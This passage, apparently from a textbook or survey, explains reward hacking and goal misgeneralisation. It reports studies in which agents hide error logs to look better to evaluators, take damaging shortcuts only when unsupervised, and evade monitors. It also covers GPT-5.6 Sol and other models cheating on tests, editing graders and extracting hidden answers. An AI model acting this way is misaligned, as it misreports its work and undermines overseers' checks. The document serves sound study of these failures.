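In most of these tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, but agents still exploited the difference between them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains this by tracing the correlation to how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as the way people drive, and picks a proxy that works for it. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy, or reference policy.

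A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues', because a mediocre policy does not count as hacking if it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

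Among human drivers, high speeds go with short commutes. People almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation reveals nothing about what happens when a car does. The remedy is to penalise the agent for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

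Here χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the states and actions that the new policy visits, of

(new frequency / reference frequency) − 1

If the reference policy does something 1% of the time and the new policy does it 20% of the time, with the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged, χ² is about 3.6. If the reference policy never does it but the new policy does, χ² is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee.

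If the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 when χ² = 1. When χ² = 3.6, the bound drops to about −0.2, so the same proxy gain might come with a true loss. The agent therefore maximises its proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the standard deviation of the proxy times √(1 − r²) and so increases as the correlation weakens.

Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they train on human preferences, but theirs compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail over a long horizon. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step took actions that looked almost identical to the reference's. The small differences accumulated, and the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares state visits detects the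 drift because the reference policy rarely reaches those glucose levels.

The table shows the true reward in five tasks, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. For a language model that writes a single response, the two penalties are the same.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
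| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not trained | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference policy. With the penalty on visits, agents achieved 84% of the improvement over the reference policy that agents trained on the true reward achieved in the traffic task, 86% in the insulin task, and only 11% in the epidemic task. This kind of penalty discourages unusual behaviour whether it is harmful or excellent, so it suits tasks where good policies are close to the reference.

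The table also uses the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires some way to measure the objective. The designer could instead calculate λ from the formula, but would have to estimate r from cases with known true rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

### Evaluators that see less than the agent

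In the table's gridworld, a robot has to water tomatoes. The proxy rewards it for tomatoes that appear watered, and all of them appear watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. The robot earns reward for the right observation, whether or not the tomatoes are watered, as with the coffee robot's faulty event labels.

People who judge an agent's work are in the same position when they see only part of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an agent's attempts and the agent learns a reward from their choices. In the paper's model, the agent observes the whole environment state, but the evaluator sees only observations of it. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and judges each attempt by its expected return under that belief. If observations are deterministic, standard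 RLHF trains the agent to maximise how good its work looks to the evaluator.

In one of their examples, an agent has installed a driver and may now try to install a second program. The total value of the job is 11 if the second installation succeeds, −4 if it fails with an error message, and 1 if the agent stops after the driver. The agent can also suppress error messages. In this version, a hidden failure gives a total of −5 because the user would rather know about it. The evaluator reads only the log, where a hidden failure looks the same as a decision to stop.

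Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees no message about the second program thinks a hidden failure and a decision to stop are equally likely. The evaluator would then estimate the value of a log without that message as ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2.

| Policy | True average value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
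| Try, and hide errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because the state aliasing is in the evaluator's observations, where two outcomes with different values look the same. Giving the agent more information would change nothing, since it already has access to whether the installation failed.

The agent loses its incentive to hide errors once the evaluator is more than 5/6 sure that a silent log conceals a failure. But this suspicion can also lead the agent to make attempts it shouldn't. If installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop, which has a value of 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values a silent log at −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging any errors averages −2.5, so the agent tries an installation that will probably fail,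 in order to show that it has hidden nothing.

In the first fault, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the agent looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In the second, which they call overjustification, the agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that if observations are deterministic and no policy both looks best and is best, a policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults relative to one that is best.

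If the developers know what the evaluator believes, they can allow for it when they infer the reward. In four small tests, this led to the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the remaining test, which is the case from the table. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developers cannot tell from the evaluator's choices whether suppression matters when nothing goes wrong. Several reward functions therefore fit the feedback equally well, and some of them favour hiding errors.

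### Rewards that go unrecorded

At other times the evaluator is absent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) credits Parisi and colleagues (2024) with a model for this situation, the monitored MDP, which combines an ordinary environment that generates rewards with a monitor that controls whether the agent receives them. In the notation of *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent gets either a number or the symbol ⊥, for "unobservable". In a POMDP the agent may not see the environment state, whereas in a monitored MDP it may not see the reward, as *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains.

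Suppose the hospital robot can take a shortcut that saves time worth 0.3 but scrapes a wall, causing damage worth −0.5. The shortcut is worth −0.2 overall. A supervisor is present half the time and records damage only then. If the engineers enter unrecorded damage as 0, the average recorded reward for the shortcut is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the robot takes it.

If the robot can tell whether the supervisor is present, it can take the shortcut only when alone, for an apparent gain of 0.3 each time. The extra input raises the recorded return but does not discourage the unrecorded damage.

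A monitored MDP treats an unobserved reward as unknown, not as zero. Parisi and colleagues had the agent estimate rewards from the times it observed them and use those estimates when it didn't. With this method, the robot would value the shortcut at −0.2 whether or not anyone was watching. The supervisor's presence is still a useful input because it indicates whether a recorded reward is available to learn from.

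The method works only if the agent sees the relevant rewards often enough, which can require actions that are not part of the best policy. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent must first push a button that switches the monitor on. The method also requires damage to carry the same penalty whether or not it is watched.

### Language-model agents graded by tests

Developers often grade programming agents by running automated tests on the agents' code. A test is only a partial observation of a program because it checks particular cases, not whether the program does everything the user asked.

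METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

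| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same attempts by the same model. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

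METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded, partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A developer who used the raw test results as a training reward would reward attempts that METR scores as failures.

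METR had to judge which attempts were cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids that judgement by changing the tests to contradict the written task and telling the agent to follow the written task where the two conflict. No correct program can pass, so every pass shows that the agent broke this instruction. The benchmark has 349 such tasks built from the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and 103 from the shorter programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench. Each task has one version with a single wrong test and another with tests that contradict each other.

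GPT-5 passed 76% of the software tasks that had one wrong test and 54% of those that had contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the puzzles that had one wrong test. More capable models generally cheated more, similar to what Pan and colleagues found, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict instructions to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33% of the time under the same strict instructions. Strict instructions worked less well on the software tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time with them and 66% of the time with looser ones.

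### Should the agent see the grader?

Tests can give the agent useful details that the written task omits. But passing them is also the agent's goal, so an agent that can see or change the tests can try to pass them without solving the task. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on the software tasks.

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
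| Read and change | Common | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | High |
| Hidden | Near zero | Reduced |

Read-only access to the tests worked well for Claude Opus 4.1 because that model cheated mainly by changing them. It was less effective for models that had other ways to pass. Hiding the tests reduced cheating the most, but it also removed information that models needed to solve the tasks honestly.

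Agents sometimes gain access to tests that were meant to be hidden. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes obtained information about a hidden test suite, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Leaving the grader out of the initial observation is therefore not enough, and a designer has to treat it as part of the environment state that the agent may reach.

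Zhong and colleagues also tested models whose training had finished. During training, a hidden grader still determines the reward, so it can influence the policy without appearing in the agent's input. OpenAI's boat would probably have learned to circle even if the engineers had covered the score on the screen, because hitting targets would still have raised the return. If hidden tests never check how a program handles an empty file, an agent trained on them has no incentive to handle empty files correctly. To find such gaps, developers need checks that are not used in training.

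Developers can also have another language model read the agent's work and flag cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software tasks. Suppose the reward is 1 for an unflagged pass, −1 for a flagged pass and 0 for an honest failure. If the monitor catches 65% of cheating, the average reward for passing by cheating is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, which is worse than failing honestly. If it catches 42%, the average is 0.58 − 0.42 = +0.16, which is better than failing honestly.

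Even at 65%, the attempts that escape the monitor earn the full reward, so training may favour forms of cheating that the monitor misses. This is the same problem Lang and colleagues identified, but with a language model as the evaluator. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI chose not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

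### Improving the measure

Penalties and hidden tests limit what an agent can gain from a faulty measure, but they don't fix the measure. In CoastRunners, a reward for finishing the race would have been easy to define. No single outcome captures everything users want from a household robot or a programming assistant, so developers have to improve the measure as they discover its faults.

OpenAI suggested in 2016 that the boat could learn from human demonstrations, or from occasional human judgements of its driving. Most people try to finish the race, so demonstrations would have kept the boat on the course, as a reference policy would. Human judgements can also cover behaviour that no demonstration contains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward, and proves under its assumptions that the best policy for the corrected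 reward does at least as well as the reference policy. The quality of the correction depends on the feedback. For example, a person who sees only the log would still approve of the agent that hides its errors.

Designers can make some improvements just by recognising another acceptable outcome. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a person. On software tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small loss on the original tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. To encourage this behaviour in training, a developer has to reward it, because an agent that gets 0 both for failing an impossible task and for reporting it gains nothing by reporting it.

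Penalising departures from a reference policy is most useful when ordinary behaviour is already good and the designer wants a modest improvement. It is less useful when the aim is to find a strategy that nobody has tried, because it penalises the behaviour the designer wants. More then depends on how well the reward measures the objective, and on checking the agent's work in ways that the reward does not use. Even if the reward is correct in every training situation, an agent can learn the wrong goal if pursuing that goal would have earned the same reward in training.

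## How the encoding affects generalisation to new situations

Whether an agent pursues the intended goal in a new situation depends partly on what the encoding includes in the agent state and which situations it represents as alike. The agent state has to include the necessary inputs, but leaving out irrelevant ones matters too, because the policy could come to rely on any of them by mistake.

### What merged states must have in common

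State abstraction means treating several states as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges the known methods in a hierarchy according to what the merged states must share. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises when an agent can still find the best policy after merging.

| Merged states must share | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
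|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between merged groups | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may not settle if exploration changes |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Each requirement is weaker than the one above it, so it allows more states to be merged. In one gridworld with four state variables, an agent needs three of them to preserve the optimal action values, two to preserve the best action and its value, and one to preserve the best action alone. Planning with that single variable gives a worse policy, even though the best policy depends only on that variable.

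*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) shows how this can happen with two variables, X and Y, and two actions, A and B. The agent acts once at X = 0 and once at X = 1.

- At X = 0, action A pays 0 and leads to a state that pays 3 whatever the agent does next.
- At X = 0, action B pays 1 and leads to a state that pays 0 for A and 1 for B.

Both second states have X = 1 and differ only in Y. The policy "A first, then B" does not use Y and earns 3, the most possible. But a learner that ignores Y must give both second states the same value v. It values A at 0 + v and B at 1 + v, so it chooses B first whatever v is, and earns 1 + 1 = 2.

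The merged states have the same best action but are worth 3 and 1, and the learner needs that difference to choose its first action. The representation without Y is sufficient in the sense defined earlier, but ordinary learning methods can't find the best policy with it.

To fix this, Jong and Stone have the agent ignore Y only when choosing actions inside a temporary routine. When the routine ends, the agent uses all the variables to estimate the value of the state it has reached. If the routine does badly, the agent learns not to start it.

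They also warn that an irrelevant variable can look relevant. If two actions are equally good, errors in the learned values will make one look better in some states and the other in others. They therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and applied a statistical test to the results. A relevant variable can also look irrelevant if another input carries the same information. Under a fixed time limit, for example, an agent that has elapsed time doesn't need remaining time, and vice versa, but it may need one of them.

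### Merging states with equivalent futures

Bisimulation is the strictest kind of abstraction in the table. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same expected reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of merged states. Two hospital corridors that differ only in the pictures on their walls are bisimilar, but the two identical-looking junctions are not, because turning left is correct at only one of them.

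Exact matches are rare, so researchers use a distance instead. For a fixed policy, *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives it as

d(s₁, s₂) = |R(s₁) − R(s₂)| + γ W(P(s₁), P(s₂))

The first term is the difference in expected reward. W is the average distance between the two states' possible next states, paired as closely as their probabilities allow. If a robot always turns left, earns 1 at junction A and 0 at junction B, and then stops, the junctions are 1 apart. At γ = 0.9, the corridor cells one step before the junctions are 0.9 apart, and those ten steps before are 0.35 apart.

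An agent can train its encoder, the network that turns observations into an agent state, to reproduce these distances. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual method, which penalises the squared difference between d and the distance between the two encodings. States with similar consequences end up close together even if they look different, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to others near it.

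The method has trouble with sparse rewards because, until the agent finds a reward, every distance is zero and the encoder can map all states to the same point. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two additions that help: an exploration bonus, and a second training task of predicting which action links two successive states.

Averaging rewards over a policy's actions can also hide differences between states. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, a state where they give rewards of 1 and 0 has the same expected reward as one where they give 0 and 1. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace one weakness of the usual bisimulation metric to an imprecise definition of the reward gap, and compare state-action pairs instead. They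 also adapt the relative weight of rewards and next states during training.

### When the goal changes

Bisimulation preserves everything that matters for one reward and can discard the rest. If the hospital robot earns reward only for parcels, its encoder can merge a state where the laundry cart is full with one where it is empty. If the designers later ask the robot to empty full carts, the two states need different actions, but the robot cannot tell them apart.

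Coarser abstractions are even more fragile. Jong and Stone tested their abstraction on a simulated taxi task with 500 states, which combine the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. The destination doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, so ignoring it until then leaves 200 states. But if the taxi must refuse trips to a particular destination, the destination also matters before pick-up.

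An agent can instead store facts about the environment separately from the reward. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts bisimulation with methods such as the successor representation, which encode the environment's dynamics directly. The successor representation records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by new rewards gives the value of the agent's current policy under the new goal, without further experience.

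Another is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | z, g), which takes the goal g as an input alongside the agent state z. The agent in the Pong experiment had such a policy, since its initial stock specified the score to aim for. For such a policy, the agent state must distinguish any two situations that need different actions under at least one goal the agent may receive.

Walsh and colleagues choose variables for a family of tasks by solving a sample of them and keeping every variable that matters in at least one. Their method's guarantee requires a large sample. If a variable matters in 1% of tasks, a sample of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees that hold over a distribution of tasks.

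A policy may ignore the goal it is given. Robots now often run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. If every training scene with a drawer came with the instruction to open it, the image alone is enough to predict the right movement. *LangForce* (2026) traces the neglect of instructions to such data. It compares the policy with one that receives only the image, and rewards the original policy for what the instruction adds. *CofactVLA* (2026) also uses a copy of the input with the instruction masked, and reports that its success rate with real robots in unfamiliar conditions rose by 52.3 percentage points.

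The instruction can also mislead a policy. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) examines robot policies after someone moves the target object, and finds that a shortcut from the instruction can override what the camera shows.

### Timers, brake lights and other misleading inputs

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog* and rewarded them for moving to the right. Maps of which pixels affected the agents' decisions highlighted the timer, the scoreboard and background clouds. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000.

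The timer worked as a cue because the levels were the same every time, so the time shown indicated how far Sonic had got and what lay ahead. In a new level, the same time corresponds to a different situation. When the team covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are modest but probably real.

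Song and colleagues explain the fault by splitting each observation into a part that means the same in every level and a part that varies between levels. A simple case has one number of each kind. Let the correct action equal x, and suppose that a background feature y happens to equal x throughout the training level. The rule

a = αx + (1 − α)y

is then perfect for every α. In a new level where y = −x, it gives (2α − 1)x, which is correct at α = 1, zero at α = ½ and the reverse of correct at α = 0. The training reward cannot distinguish these rules, but a second training level with y = −x would leave only α = 1. In their experiments with linear systems, the gap between training and test performance grew with the number of irrelevant inputs, and wider or deeper networks reduced it.

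Imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, has a related problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that receives the light as input learns to brake when the light is on. This rule matches the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing triggers the policy to start braking.

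Including past actions in the agent's input can also mislead it. If a driver repeats the previous action in 95% of video frames, a policy that always copies the previous action is right 95% of the time, but it never starts moving again once it has stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues tested it by adding the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. Agents with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the agents with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but played worse.

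De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where one policy received the car's recent path and the other did not.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The results varied widely between drives, but the effect was in the same direction on every driving measure. History is still useful to a driver, for instance to judge the speed of other cars, so De Haan and colleagues look for the harmful inputs instead of discarding the whole history. They train one network that can act with any subset of its inputs, try different subsets in the environment, and favour those that earn the most reward. Ten inputs give 1,024 subsets, so they use a simple model to estimate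 from a few trials how much each input helps. If an expert is available, the expert's answers in selected states can replace the trials.

Ordinary reinforcement learning corrects the copycat fault, because the agent acts during training and gets a low return if it never starts moving. It does not correct the reliance on Sonic's timer, because an agent that relies on the timer still earns a high return in every training level.

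More recent remedies for imitation learning's problems use human knowledge of what matters to the task. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood beside it. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they perform a task and trains the agent to attend to the same places.

### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first showed experimentally that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent generally ran past it to the end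 of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

The reward was correct in both cases, so this differs from a hackable proxy. The agent also had all the information it needed, since the coin was on the screen. But in the training levels, a policy could ignore the coin's position and still be optimal, which made the position irrelevant in Jong and Stone's sense. An encoding that merged training states by their best action could therefore have discarded the coin.

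When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed only in the last 20% of the level, but anywhere within it, could collect coins placed anywhere in the level. A maze task needed more variation, because the agent kept using location as a cue until the upper-right region where cheese appeared was quite large.

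Two more of Langosco and colleagues' experiments show other ways an agent can learn the wrong goal. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

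Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one by asking whether its behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a rule with no goal. If so, and the agent's reward is low, the agent has misgeneralised. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not define how low the reward has to be.

If people can read a policy, they may be able to spot poor generalisation before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees. In a gridworld where the goal and a patch of lava never moved, reading the tree showed that the agent had learned a route rather than the general task. Tests confirmed this, as the agent got stuck when the goal and lava were moved.

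### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

A few unusual levels can fix the problem only if training gives them enough weight. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does badly on the right one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at that policy, which could fail in every distinguishing level after deployment.

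An alternative approach uses regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret over all levels is smallest. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy with regret of at most ε in every level loses at most ε in expected return under any mixture of those levels, even if the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy were rare in training. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so an adversary that selects high-regret levels will keep presenting those levels.

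Regret is a better objective for the adversary here than low return. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, and an adversary that selected mazes for low return could fill training with them. These mazes have zero regret, because no policy could do better.

The team tested the idea in three small maze tasks, varying α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the tasks and 1% in the third. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible return for each, was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero.

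In practice, nobody knows the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This worked badly in the task with keys and chests, where one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never got more than 1, an agent that still gets 1 appears to have no regret, so the adversary does not select the level.

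The method also depends on which levels training can reach. An adversary that only replays old levels cannot find distinguishing levels that never occur, but one that could create them through edits still prevented the fault. The reward must also be correct in unusual levels, which designers are least likely to have checked.

### Language-model agents that follow the wrong cue

Language-model agents pick up misleading cues from text. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search the web or run code. If a superficial cue in the prompt tends to accompany tasks that need a tool, the agent may learn to use the tool whenever the cue appears. In tests that kept the cue but removed the need for the tool, unnecessary tool calls rose by up to 39%.

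In the conditions tested, this happened only when the agent had already learned to use the tool reliably. That fits Langosco and colleagues' view that an agent needs robust skills before it can misapply them. Adding a reward for each tool call that another language model judged necessary largely removed the habit without harming performance. That model's judgements then become part of the reward, so they carry the same risks as any intermediate reward.

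### Acting in an environment the agent has not seen

Even a well-trained agent will misread some new situations, and the best policy should allow for that. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or follow a picture of a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows.

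The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the task is fully observed. But the agent has not seen enough maps to know how to read this one, and the otters' location is in effect hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. Let D be the agent's training experience. At the start of each episode, nature draws an environment M from

P(M | D)

the probability of each possible environment given that experience. The agent observes the ordinary state s but not M. They prove that a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected return in the real test environment, provided that the agent's initial probabilities were right.

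One experiment turns image classification into a sequence of guesses. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names the item. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing until it is correct. The picture determines the answer, so in training the best policy always gives the same label for the same picture. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, an agent trained this way repeats that guess forever.

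If the agent gives an item an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat, always guessing "shirt" incurs a total discounted penalty of 100 when the item is a coat, at γ = 0.99, or 20 on average. Guessing "coat" after a failure reduces the average penalty to 0.2. This better policy works only if the agent state records failed guesses. The agent has learned to name the training pictures correctly on the first guess, so the record is useless there, and a relevance test on those pictures would discard it. Ghosh and colleagues also propose training several policies together to approximate the best policy for the epistemic POMDP, and report significant gains on a set of games that includes CoinRun.

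Training can similarly narrow the range of solutions that language-model agents try. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents on puzzles unlike their earlier training, including Sokoban and Sudoku. The success rate of the agent's most likely attempt rose slightly, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell. To illustrate the difference, a hypothetical agent with a 20% chance on every attempt at every puzzle solves 83% of puzzles within eight attempts, while one that always solves the same quarter and never the rest stays at 25%. The result doesn't directly test Ghosh and colleagues' theory, but an agent that has stopped trying alternatives is less able to recover when its first attempt fails.

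### Keeping the clock without relying on it

In the Last Moment problem, an agent without a clock could not act well, but in *Sonic* agents did better with the timer covered. These results are compatible, since the deadline changed the best action in the Last Moment problem, while the timer in *Sonic* mattered only because it happened to indicate position.

Many tasks include some decisions that depend on the time remaining and others that don't. For example, an agent in a game might have to jump over a pit whenever it reaches one, but take a dangerous shortcut only if fewer than 10 seconds remain. If every training episode uses the same level and starts with a full clock, the agent always reaches the pit at the same time. It can then learn to jump when the clock shows that time, rather than when it sees the pit, and it may never encounter the pit with little time left.

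| Timer | Training episodes | Can learn to jump at the pit in any level | Can learn when to use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Always the same | Not reliably | No |
| Hidden | Varied levels and starting times | Yes | No |
| Shown | Varied levels and starting times | Yes | Yes |

When the pit and the clock vary independently, timing jumps by the clock earns less reward than jumping at the pit, so training discourages it. Taking the shortcut is still worthwhile only when time is short, so the agent has a reason to keep using the clock to decide when to take it. An agent can also learn to misuse a score. Pig players need both scores, but an agent that practised only close games could learn to use its own score as a substitute for its opponent's.

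Removing an input is right only if the objective never depends on it. Otherwise, the designer has to break the input's accidental correlations during training. Held-out levels from the same source contain the same correlations, so testing on them can miss the problem. De Haan and colleagues' policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out recordings, and the fault appeared only when the policies controlled the car or game. A useful test changes one cue at a time, for example by starting a familiar level with half the time already gone.
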